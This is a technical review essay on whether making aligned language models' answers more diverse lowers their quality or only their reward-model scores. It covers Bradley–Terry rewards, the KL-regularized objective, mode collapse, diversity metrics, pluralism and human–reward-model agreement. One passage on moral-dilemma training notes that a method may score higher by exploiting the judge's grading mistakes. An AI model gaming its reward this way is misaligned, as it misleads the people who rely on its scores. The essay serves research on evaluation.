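# Quality and diversity in aligned language models: is lower mean reward a real cost or a measurement artefact?

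## What reward scores measure and why diversity appears to lower them

A large language model writes text by repeatedly sampling the next word or word fragment from a probability distribution, so one prompt can lead to many different answers. Developers first train a base model to predict text from a very large corpus, then train it further on demonstrations, human preferences or other rewards to produce an aligned model. Aligned models follow instructions far better than base models, but their answers are less varied. Even when a prompt has many acceptable answers, an aligned model often repeats one or a few of them, a pattern known as mode collapse. To judge quality, researchers commonly use a reward model, which gives each answer a single score, and average the scores of answers sampled one at a time. This average, the mean reward, often falls when a method makes answers more varied. Researchers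 disagree about whether the fall means that users get something worse.

In a pilot study for *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the base and aligned versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. They used open-ended prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They drew ten answers per prompt from each model, grouped equivalent answers into clusters, and scored each answer with the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. The base model's ten answers formed 8.13 clusters on average and earned a mean reward of 1.28. The aligned model's answers formed 2.58 clusters and earned 7.62. In the paper's summary, the base model is 3.15 times as diverse and the aligned model has 5.95 times the quality.

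The two models differ in more than diversity, so these figures don't measure how much quality is lost when diversity increases. A base model continues text, and given a request it may answer, or it may add further requests, drift off topic or repeat itself. Its low score therefore combines any loss due to variety with the loss from not doing what the user asked. These failures also inflate the cluster count, since ten unrelated failures count as ten distinct answers. To measure the effect of diversity alone, an experimenter would need models that follow instructions equally well and differ only in how widely their answers vary.

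The figure of 5.95 has a further defect, which comes from the way reward models acquire their scores.

### From comparisons to scores

The training data for a reward model consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the preferred one. The usual statistical model for such data is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a strength and sets its chance of winning equal to its share of the pair's combined strength. As *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) sets out, the strength is e raised to the power of the reward r. For a prompt x and two answers a and b, this gives

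P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

A reward gap of zero means even odds. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring response wins about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) across the pairs. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) built the pilot's scorer with this loss and tested seven alternatives, none of which did better overall.

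The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a formal proposition and notes that the loss indicates only whether an answer should outscore another answer to the same prompt, not whether it is good in absolute terms. The scale has no natural zero, so ratios on it are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score in the pilot would turn 1.28 and 7.62 into 11.28 and 17.62, and the aligned model would score 1.56 times as high as the other model. Subtracting 1 instead would make the ratio about 24. The difference stays at 6.34 in both cases because the two models answered the same prompts.

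The pilot follows the protocol of *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well models produce several distinct and good answers. The protocol converts raw rewards into whole-number grades from 1 to 10, calibrated against GPT-4's judgements. Wang and colleagues do not state whether their two averages are raw rewards or grades. If they are grades, the ratio between them still depends on the scale's arbitrary minimum, and the base model's average of 1.28 means that at least 72% of its answers received the lowest grade. Most of the diversity in the pilot would then be among answers with that grade.

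The scores also depend on the comparisons used to train the reward model. Liu and colleagues assembled 81,973 pairs for the Skywork model. In 59,539 of them, aligned Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 models wrote both answers, and another reward model, ArmoRM, chose the winner. Human annotators labelled fewer than 14,000 pairs. Of the 59,539 pairs, about half concern mathematics and 794 (1.33%) concern creative writing. The pilot therefore used the Skywork model to score open-ended conversation, although the model had little training on creative requests and probably less on anything resembling a base model's output. This is a reason to treat its scores with caution, though it does not show which way they err.

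### The training objective

Developers use reward models to train language models as well as to evaluate them. The standard objective, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it, is to choose the model π that maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

over prompts x and the answers y that π gives to them. Here π₀ is a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. Averaged over answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets the weight of the penalty for moving. The best possible π has a simple form:

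π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A constant added to all the rewards for a prompt cancels out here too, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves.

A small β makes this multiplication strongly favour higher-reward answers. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 1, the trained model gives the stronger answer 2.7 times as often as the weaker one with β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often with β = 0.1. In the second case the weaker answer almost disappears, even though a reward gap of 1 means people would choose it in about 27% of comparisons. The objective doesn't reward a model for offering both answers, because r scores each one alone. The penalty preserves some variety,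 but no more than the reference model had.

The same formula explains why restoring diversity tends to lower the mean reward. As 1/β rises, the mean reward of the optimal model grows at a rate equal to the variance of the reward among its answers, which is never negative. Raising β moves the model back towards the more varied reference, so it must lower the mean reward or leave it unchanged. This holds even if r is wrong about which answers people like. It is not guaranteed for a scorer that was not used in training, but if that scorer reflects similar preferences, its mean score will usually fall too.

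### How researchers count diversity

The pilot's cluster count comes from NoveltyBench, in which Zhang and colleagues treat two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this standard and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. It agreed with the human labels on 79% of the remaining 100. To count clusters, a program compares each answer in turn with a random member of every existing cluster. The answer joins the first cluster that matches, or starts a new one if none does. The result is easy to interpret, but a classifier that errs on about a fifth of pairs can split or merge clusters wrongly. The count also ignores how evenly the answers are spread, so nine identical answers and one different answer score the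 same as an even split between two answers.

Another approach converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and averages the distance between all pairs. This average rises more slowly as variety grows. If answers divide equally among completely dissimilar kinds, it is 0.5 for two kinds, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections in which they varied one property at a time: the number of categories, how evenly items were spread across them, or how far apart the categories were. Average pairwise distance did worse than several alternatives on all three, and they advise against using it. No measure responded to one property alone. The ranking shifted somewhat with the choice of embedding model, and it may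 not carry over to sets of ten answers because each collection held 10,000 items.

The Vendi score avoids the flattening. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) start from a table K of the similarities between all n answers, where each answer has similarity 1 with itself. They divide the table by n, compute its eigenvalues λ and define the score as exp(−Σ λ log λ). The score is an effective number of distinct answers, ranging from 1 when all answers are identical to n when they have nothing in common. Five answers of one kind and five of a wholly different kind score 2, while nine of one and one of the other score about 1.38. Doubling the number of equally common kinds doubles the score, so "twice as diverse" has a definite meaning, unlike "5.95 times as much quality".

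Discounting for uneven spread is a problem when the rare answers are the ones of interest. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) gives an example with four classes, one of them rare, in which the standard score stays near 3. Variants that give more weight to rare classes recover the fourth. None of these measures accounts for quality, so a model that produces ten kinds of nonsense scores well on all of them.

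### Pluralism

Some researchers want diversity for the sake of pluralism, the aim that a model should serve or represent people whose values and tastes differ. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish three senses of the term:

- **Overton pluralism.** The model responds to a question with the full range of reasonable answers, as a list or a synthesis. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.
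- **Steerable pluralism.** The model can faithfully adopt a perspective on request, such as a school of ethics or the outlook of a particular community.
- **Distributional pluralism.** The model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

Of these aims, only distributional pluralism requires answers to vary from sample to sample. A model that answers a question about the voting age ten times with the same balanced survey of opinion produces one cluster but achieves full Overton pluralism, and a steerable model can repeat itself until a user specifies a perspective. Distributional pluralism also requires the answers to appear in the right proportions. If 90% of a population would say yes, a model that says yes half the time is more diverse than that population but represents it less well.

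Sorensen and colleagues discuss difficulties with each sense. Someone must decide which answers are reasonable, and a badly chosen range can make fringe views appear as credible as well-supported ones. Steering a model by broad group labels can lead to stereotyping. Matching a population reproduces its harmful opinions as often as people in it hold them, and it is unclear which population a general assistant should match.

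Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, makes a similar distinction between diversity across responses and pluralism within one response, and argues that the value of each depends on the task. Ten different answers can be useful in a brainstorming session, but if a model gives ten different answers when asked for the capital of France, at least nine are wrong. When more varied responses lower mean reward, the fall is therefore easier to explain on a factual prompt than on a request for a poem.

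### Readings of a fall in mean reward

Researchers have three main explanations for why mean reward can drop when a method makes a model's answers more varied. All three may contribute to the same drop.

One explanation for the lower mean reward is that the answers are worse. On this view, the aligned model had concentrated on good answers, and increasing diversity adds weaker ones, which is a real loss for the people who receive them. If so, human judges who rate the answers one at a time should also rate them lower, and scores from a more accurate reward model should fall by a similar amount. Discarding the poor answers should also remove much of the added diversity.

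Another explanation is that the reward model is biased. It may score an unusual answer lower than a familiar one that people like just as much, in which case some or all of the drop in reward is a measurement artefact. If so, human ratings should hold steady while the reward drops, and the size of the drop should depend on the reward model used. Reward models differ enough in benchmark performance to make such dependence possible. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 70.5 over seven benchmarks for the scorer used in the pilot, and 88.6 for its best successor.

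Wang and colleagues also report a case in which human ratings differed from reward scores. They compared the aligned model with their own method, which switches between the base and aligned models as it writes, at settings where the rewards were nearly equal (5.93 for the aligned model and 5.85 for the combination). On a five-point scale, four human raters gave the aligned model 2.83 and the combination 4.04 on 20 NoveltyBench prompts, and 3.44 and 3.83 on 20 WildChat prompts. This small test shows that people can notice a difference in quality between answers with similar rewards, but not that the scorer penalised answers for being unusual, since the two methods' answers may have differed in other ways.

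The remaining explanation is that the error comes from averaging over single answers, which misses the benefit of variety to users who see more than one. Suppose that 60 of every 100 users want answer A, 40 want answer B, and the model cannot tell them apart. An accurate reward model scores A higher. A model that always gives A satisfies 60% of users with one answer. A model that gives A and B equally often satisfies 50%, so its mean reward is rightly lower. But if each user samples two answers, the first model still satisfies 60%, while the second satisfies 75%.

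If this reading is right, the ranking of models should change with the number of answers a user sees. Zhang and colleagues found that, within the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, larger models did better when only one answer counted but did worse relative to smaller ones as the simulated user asked for more. On a measure that gives no credit for repetition, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model scored 4.63 over ten answers, and the 27-billion-parameter model scored 3.77. The quality half of that measure comes from a version of the same Skywork reward model, so any bias in that model affects this result too.

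## The case that diversity costs quality

If reward scores measure quality accurately, giving a range of answers lowers average quality unless those answers all tie for the highest reward. The mean reward is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's reward times its probability. It is highest when all the probability is on the answer with the highest reward. Moving some of that probability to another answer lowers the mean by the amount moved times the gap between the two rewards.

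Answers rarely get exactly the same reward on a continuous scale, so varying them nearly always lowers the mean compared with always giving the best one. The size of the drop depends on how close the top rewards are. Suppose a model can choose among ten answers. If all ten rewards lie within 0.01 of the best, giving each answer equally often lowers the mean by less than 0.01. If each answer scores 0.1 less than the one above it, giving each equally often lowers the mean by 0.45. People who think diversity reduces quality expect large gaps between answers on most prompts. Their best argument is that a good answer must be accurate, relevant, complete and clear, and most changes damage at least one of these. Those who disagree expect many open-ended prompts to have a wide range of answers that are about equally good.

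*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) still treats diversity and quality as a trade-off, in which a base model gives varied but poor answers and an aligned model gives good but uniform ones. As in the pilot study, the evidence is a count of clusters and an average Skywork reward for each model. It has the same weakness, because the base model's low score partly reflects its failure to follow instructions.

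### An early comparison

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made a better-controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained Meta's open model LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts by imitating human-written summaries. They then trained a copy of that model further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that a reward model scores highly. Both models could do the task, so failure to follow instructions was much less of a problem.

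For each of 500 posts, the researchers drew 16 summaries from each model. The RLHF model's summaries varied much less in wording, measured by distinct word sequences, and in meaning, measured by embeddings. A third measure, based on how often sentences contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. GPT-4, standing in for human judges, compared the models' summaries with human-written ones and preferred the RLHF model's more often than the imitation model's. This rise in quality and fall in diversity is consistent with the arithmetic.

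Raising β, the weight of the penalty for diverging from the reference model, should move a model back towards its more varied starting point. But when Kirk and colleagues raised it, both quality and the variety among summaries of the same post fell, so training had evidently not reached the best policy for its objective. In initial tests on general instructions, they saw no meaningful differences in diversity, perhaps because their measures suit short texts better than long ones.

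Kirk and colleagues did not know whether the trade-off was fundamental. They suspected that a quality-diversity frontier exists and that the methods of the time fell short of it. A model short of the frontier could produce more diverse outputs without losing quality, so a trade-off among existing methods doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable.

### What the training objective prefers

To separate the objective from the failings of a training method, it helps to work out what perfect training would produce. For a single prompt, the objective from the previous section is to maximise

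J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ],

where the sum runs over all answers y. The previous section gave the best policy without a proof. Call it the target distribution, G:

G(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log G(y) − β log π₀(y) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the terms in π₀ and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / G(y) ).

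The first term does not depend on π. The sum in the other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from G, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest only when π equals G.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, their rewards differ by 0.1, and β is 0.05, the value that Kirk and colleagues used. The optimal policy favours the better answer by exp(0.1/0.05), or 7.4 to 1. The table compares this policy with two alternatives, with all losses measured relative to the reward of the better answer.

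| Policy | Share of better answer | Loss in mean reward | Penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer only | 100% | 0 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Optimal policy | 88% | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.028 |
| Even split | 50% | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |

Restoring an even split would lower the mean reward by a further 0.038. By the scorer's standard this loss is real, since half the answers would now be the weaker one, but it is very small. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.1 means people would choose the better answer in about 52.5% of comparisons. The objective turns this near-tie into odds of 7.4 to 1 for the better answer, so diversity can fall sharply even when the answers differ little in quality. In some tests, people rate answers as equal when reward models score them differently, in which case even the small loss is doubtful.

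### One peak or several

The same formula gives the odds between any two answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use these odds to ask when the target itself is diverse. By their informal definition, a target has several peaks if all the high-reward answers have high probability. Dividing G(y₁) by G(y₂) cancels Z, so the logarithm of the odds is

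log( π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β.

When the reference model gives two answers equally often, their relative probability in the target depends only on the reward gap for a given β. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with β at 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The target then has one peak, even if a person could barely tell the answers apart.

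When two answers have equal rewards, the second term disappears and their odds are the same as in the reference model. If the reference model gives one correct answer fifteen times as often as another, so does the optimal policy, whatever the value of β. Equal rewards are common in mathematics, where a checker typically gives 1 to a right answer and 0 to a wrong one. Perfect training can therefore leave one correct solution dominant here too, although an even spread over the correct solutions would not lower the mean reward.

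If the rarer of two answers has the higher reward, the two are equally likely at only one value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which the common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and the rare answer has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. That value of β is the reward gap divided by the log-probability gap, 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. In their simulation, the preference switched from the common answer to the rare one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as predicted. Both answers remain likely when β is near 0.132, but by the formula, the rare answer is about ten billion times as likely as the common one at β = 0.01.

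A developer could keep β high to preserve more answers. In the simulations, this improved coverage of the high-reward answers, though coverage was still imperfect, and it also put more probability on low-reward ones. This supports the view that diversity reduces quality, at least when β is the only control, because a weaker preference for reward keeps bad answers along with good ones. How much of the diversity lost in real models consisted of bad answers is a separate empirical question.

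*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the penalty prevents mode collapse. This is true in the sense that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimal policy. Both conclusions are correct. An answer with a probability of one in 10⁴³ is still possible, but no user will ever see it. Mode collapse here means extreme concentration, which doesn't require any answer's probability to fall to zero.

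Researchers disagree about how much the form of the penalty matters. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that models trained on automatically checked problems often improve when they have one attempt at a problem and get worse when they have several. They argue that the field has concentrated on one version of the KL divergence and neglected alternatives that could help. GX-Chen and colleagues analysed the most familiar alternative, which measures the divergence in the opposite direction (the "forward" KL). It gives the target

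G(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward. Odds no longer grow exponentially with the reward gap. But when β is small, Λ lies just above the highest reward and the best answer still dominates, and answers with equal rewards again keep their reference odds. This doesn't rule out other divergences, but it does show that changing the penalty is not enough by itself.

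### Collapse without any difference in quality

GX-Chen and colleagues also tested a case in which the best answers earn equal rewards. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, to choose 1 or 2 uniformly at random, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. Most runs learned to earn nearly the full reward. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. Since both numbers earned the same reward, the loss of diversity brought no gain in quality.

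The optimal policy would have kept the original odds between 1 and 2. Unless the original model almost never said 2, these runs went further than the objective required. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They study an idealised learner that gradually adjusts its probabilities to raise the mean reward, with no penalty term in the equation. If p is an answer's probability and a is its advantage (its reward minus the current average), then the logarithm of the odds between answers i and j changes at the rate

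pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

Suppose two good answers have equal advantages and one is slightly more common. Multiplying by p gives the more common answer a larger boost, so it becomes more common still and its next boost is larger. If every possible answer earns the same reward, however, all the advantages are zero and the idealised odds never change. In the 1-or-2 task, badly formatted answers earned less, so both numbers had positive advantages while the model was learning the format, and 1 could become more common relative to 2. Sampling noise could have the same effect.

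Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each answer's reward by how often the answer occurs, which leads an idealised learner to give answers in proportion to their rewards. This method suits rewards with a meaningful zero. Bradley–Terry scores lack one, so adding a constant to all the scores would change how often the learner gives each answer.

GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the rewards so that the objective itself treats the top as flat. They set a threshold for a good answer and leave rewards below it alone. Among the answers above it, they pick the one that the reference model finds most likely, called the anchor. They then replace the reward of each good answer y with

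r(anchor) + β log( π₀(anchor) / π₀(y) ).

The added term exactly offsets how rare y is under the reference model, so the new target gives all the good answers the same probability. In many runs on the 1-or-2 task, this method produced the two numbers about equally often and kept the correct format.

The researchers also tried the method on real user requests, training Qwen3-1.7B. Answers to such requests can't be checked automatically, so they set the threshold at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch. The forward-KL version of the new method reached a mean training reward of 15.33, slightly below the 15.56 of RLOO, an ordinary training method. This is expected of a method that doesn't distinguish among answers above the threshold. On the NoveltyBench prompts, scored by a different Skywork model, the new method had the higher reward, 1.60 against 1.28, and gave more distinct answers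 out of ten, 4.62 against 3.88. Both NoveltyBench gaps are about twice their standard error, and an embedding-based measure showed almost no difference in diversity. The reversal in reward could come from the new prompts or the new scorer, so it is suggestive evidence that the small loss in training reward was not a general loss of quality.

The table in GX-Chen and colleagues also includes the model before training, which had a reward of 10.94 and 4.01 distinct answers. RLOO raised the training reward by 4.62 points and reduced the number of distinct answers by 0.13, well within the margin of error. On these requests, higher reward did not require a noticeable loss of diversity.

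### A test on moral dilemmas

Moral questions look like a natural place to find a flat top, since people with different values can defend different answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, expected methods that preserve diversity to do better on such questions, and found that they did not. (This is a different team from the one behind NoveltyBench.)

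The test uses *MoReBench*, a benchmark of 1,000 moral scenarios with more than 23,000 criteria describing what experts considered essential to include or avoid. These include identifying moral considerations, weighing trade-offs and giving advice that someone could act on. A separate set of 150 examples, MoReBench-Theory, tests whether a model can reason within a given framework: utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics or justice as fairness. The benchmark's designers chose moral dilemmas partly because they allow "multiple defensible conclusions".

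Each criterion has a weight, positive for something an answer should contain and negative for something it should avoid. To turn the criteria into a reward, Zhang and colleagues use

r = (positive weight met / total positive weight) − (negative weight triggered / total negative weight).

An answer that meets every positive criterion and triggers no negative one earns 1, and the worst possible answer earns −1. MoReBench normally uses GPT-5 to check the criteria, which would be too slow and expensive for the many answers that training produces. So the researchers had GPT-5 grade answers from a range of models and trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to reproduce the grades. The smaller model agreed with GPT-5 87.07% of the time on the main scenarios (MoReBench-Public) and 69.21% of the time on MoReBench-Theory.

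Qwen2.5-7B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were each trained with five methods. Four of these (PPO, GRPO, REINFORCE++ and DAPO) maximise reward. The fifth, FlowRL, trains the model towards a target distribution in which higher-reward answers are more likely. The table gives the average score over eight answers per question.

| Method | Qwen, Public | Qwen, Theory | Llama, Public | Llama, Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
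| No further training | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| PPO | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| GRPO | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| FlowRL | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

DAPO, a reward-maximising method, did best in every column. FlowRL beat PPO and GRPO throughout, and beat REINFORCE++ on Theory but not on Public. The reward-maximising methods differ from one another more than FlowRL differs from DAPO, so details of the algorithms may matter more here than whether a method is designed for diversity. Averaging over eight answers doesn't test the benefit of variety, since eight different good answers score the same as one good answer repeated eight times.

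To explain the result, Zhang and colleagues compared high-reward answers to moral questions from MoReBench-Public and mathematics problems from MATH-500. They embedded 500 such answers per question and plotted them in two dimensions. In the six cases they show, the mathematical answers form several separate clusters, which they interpret as different solution strategies, while the moral answers gather around one main region. On this account, high-reward answers vary less in moral reasoning than in mathematics, so a method that spreads probability widely gives some of it to weaker answers.

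The researchers also examined answers to a dilemma in which a brand offers a fashion blogger career opportunities in return for a positive review of a poor dress. Two answers each from FlowRL, DAPO and REINFORCE++ varied in wording but gave almost the same advice. All six described the situation, listed the pros and cons of two options, and recommended writing an honest but constructive review and approaching the brand privately.

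### Whether the moral peak comes from the evaluator

Comparing morality with mathematics also means comparing two ways of giving rewards. A mathematics checker usually tests only the final answer, so every method that reaches the correct one earns the same reward. The moral rubric has about 23 criteria per scenario and covers the reasoning that leads to the answer. High-reward mathematical solutions would probably look more alike if an expert graded them on 23 points of method and presentation, and judging moral answers only on whether the conclusion was defensible would probably make the high-reward ones more varied.

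The rubric also gives a response more points for mentioning more of the considerations that experts listed, so the best strategy is often to survey them all and then recommend a compromise. This is close to Overton pluralism, which doesn't require answers to vary from sample to sample. A person who wants this kind of advice may well be better served by getting the same synthesis each time than by a selection of one-sided answers. This interpretation of the study best supports the view that diversity costs quality.

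Other recommendations might also earn a high reward. Suppose that two recommendations meet the same criteria equally well. GX-Chen and colleagues' result on equal rewards implies that even perfect training would leave their relative odds the same as in the original model, and the feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe could further raise the odds of the likelier one. The six similar answers about the blogger may therefore reflect the tendencies of the original models. The map has the same problem, because it can show only the high-reward answers that models happened to write. It is also weak evidence because it shows six cases without a numerical measure of spread, and its projection method, t-SNE, doesn't reliably preserve cluster sizes or the distances between clusters. The embeddings may also place two opposite recommendations close together if they discuss the same dilemma in similar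 words.

FlowRL is a weak representative of methods that preserve diversity. In Zhang and colleagues' formulation of its target, an answer's probability grows exponentially with its reward, as in the optimal policy for ordinary training with a uniform reference model. Such a target can have a single sharp peak. When Sinha and colleagues tested FlowRL on a simple grid with four equally good peaks, it put most of its probability on one of them, as GRPO did, while their own method covered all four. FlowRL's failure to beat DAPO on moral questions could therefore mean that diversity didn't help, or that FlowRL provided little of it. Measuring the diversity of each trained model's answers would help distinguish these explanations.

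The same small judge supplied the rewards during training and graded the trained models, so a method that is better at exploiting the judge's mistakes will score higher whether or not its answers are better. The risk is greatest on MoReBench-Theory, where the judge disagreed with GPT-5 almost a third of the time. Having GPT-5 or human experts regrade the final answers would show how much of DAPO's lead remains.

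In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues concluded that alignment tasks do not inherently require algorithms that preserve diversity. A later version of the study, *Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment*, which appeared at an ICML 2026 workshop, draws a narrower conclusion. Its abstract still reports that reward-maximising methods matched or beat FlowRL, but adds that the results "do not imply that diversity is unimportant in alignment". It also drops the comparison with mathematics and describes high-reward moral answers as often more concentrated "under current rubric-grounded rewards". On this account, whether a task needs a method that preserves diversity depends on the particular evaluator's rewards, and researchers have to establish it case by case.

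## The case that reward models undervalue uncommon answers

We can write a reward model's score for an answer as r = q + e, where q is the score that people's judgements would justify and e is the reward model's error. When a method makes answers more varied, the mean reward changes by the change in average q plus the change in average e. Random errors largely cancel over many answers, so errors create a measurement artefact only if the reward model tends to score uncommon answers lower, or common ones higher, than people's judgements would justify.

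Most experiments on reward models measure how often the models disagree with people. Few check whether the disagreement is worse for uncommon answers, so the evidence that reward models undervalue these answers is less direct than it first appears.

### Similar answers from different models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied how similar current models' answers are and how well automatic scorers agree with people about such answers. GPT-4o identified 26,070 WildChat requests as having many valid answers, and the main experiments used 100 of these. Three people checked each of the 100 requests, and at least two of the three judged the request open-ended in 89 cases.

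The main results cover 25 models. For each model and request, the researchers sampled 50 answers and averaged the similarity of their embeddings over all pairs. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, while pairs of answers drawn at random from all the requests had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. Min-p sampling, which excludes more of the unlikely words when the model is confident, reduced similarity only a little. With min-p and a setting that makes unlikely words more probable, 61.2% of similarities still exceeded 0.8.

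Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models wrote 1,250 answers that formed two visible clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. The 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight different models on average.

Some of this similarity comes from the requests. Two descriptions of the same phone case share a subject, so their embeddings will be close even if the ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues caution that the random pairs indicate only the scale of the measure. The study doesn't include answers by people to the same requests, which would make a better baseline, or answers by base models, which would show how much of the similarity comes from alignment.

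This similarity matters because reward models learn mostly from answers that language models wrote. If those answers cluster around a river and a weaver, the training data contain few comparisons between a river and a less common answer. Reward models would then probably make larger errors on uncommon answers, but we can't tell from this alone whether the scores would be too low or too high.

### Agreement with human ratings

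To test the scorers, Jiang and colleagues took 50 of the requests and 15 model-written answers to each. Twenty-five people rated each answer from 1 to 5, which gave 18,750 ratings. Twenty-five people also compared each of ten pairs of answers per request, which gave 12,500 judgements. With 25 judgements per item, the researchers could measure both the average opinion and how much people disagreed.

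They compared these judgements with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four automated judges. The judges were GPT-4o and Prometheus, an open model built for grading, each with two sets of instructions. For the language models, the researchers used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model per token (a word or word fragment), and treated lower perplexity as a better score.

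The table gives average rank correlations with people's mean ratings. A correlation of 1 means a scorer ranks the answers exactly as people do, and 0 means no relationship. For the rows on similar quality, the researchers chose the answers with the closest mean ratings, either across all requests or within each one. For the rows on disagreement, they chose the answers whose ratings had the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the ratings were spread over the five options.

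| Answers | Language models | Reward models | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.361 | 0.330 | 0.305 |
| Most similar 40%, chosen from all requests | 0.149 | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| Most similar 40%, chosen within each request | 0.341 | 0.300 | 0.226 |
| 120 with most disagreement | 0.170 | 0.292 | 0.287 |
| 60 with most disagreement | −0.030 | 0.175 | 0.276 |
| 30 with most disagreement | −0.108 | −0.073 | 0.070 |

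In the paired comparisons, the reward models also correlate less with people when annotators disagree or consider the answers similar in quality. The six models' correlations average 0.20 across all 500 pairs, but 0.09 on the 60% that annotators most often called similar in quality. Removing the 15% of pairs on which people agreed most halves the average to 0.10. The reward model from the pilot study, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, had correlations of 0.32 on the ratings, 0.17 on all pairs and 0.03 on the pairs most often called similar in quality.

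Jiang and colleagues conclude that automatic scorers are poorly calibrated where several answers are about equally good or where tastes differ. They argue that reward models give clearly different scores to answers that people as a group like equally, and that training then teaches language models to treat one as better. If so, the exponential in the training objective would turn an arbitrary difference in scores into a strong preference for one answer.

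### What a narrower range does to a correlation

One statistical objection to this conclusion is that a correlation depends on how much the items differ as well as on how accurate the scorer is. Suppose a scorer's correlation with people is 0.50. Its square, 0.25, is the share of the variation in scores that follows the human ratings, and the remaining 0.75 is noise. Among answers whose human ratings are half as spread out, the part that follows the ratings shrinks to a quarter of its size, or 0.0625, because variance is the square of the spread. The noise stays at 0.75. The share is then 0.0625/0.8125, or 0.077, and the correlation falls to the square root of that, about 0.28, even though the scorer is exactly as accurate as before.

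In general, if the spread of human ratings shrinks to a fraction u of its original size, a correlation c becomes

uc / √(1 − c² + u²c²).

This formula predicts much of what Jiang and colleagues found. Their main filter for similar quality removes answers whose mean ratings lie far outside the middle half of all ratings, and its strictest setting keeps 598 of the 750. If the ratings followed a bell curve, this setting would reduce their spread to about 69% of the original. The reward models' average correlation would then fall from 0.33 to 0.23 with no change in accuracy; the observed figure was 0.21. For the language models, the formula predicts a fall from 0.36 to 0.26, which is about what happened. The calculation is approximate, since the formula is exact only for ordinary correlations and these are rank correlations. Still, it suggests that a special weakness on similar answers explains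 little of the drop.

The table's two rows on similar quality fit the same explanation. Choosing answers of similar quality within each request preserves the differences between requests, so the overall range of ratings narrows less than when answers are chosen from the whole pool. The reward models' correlation stays between 0.28 and 0.33 across the six ways of choosing within requests, but falls to between 0.10 and 0.16 across the four ways of choosing from the whole pool. The judges are a partial exception, because their correlation drops from 0.31 to between 0.21 and 0.24 even when answers are chosen within requests.

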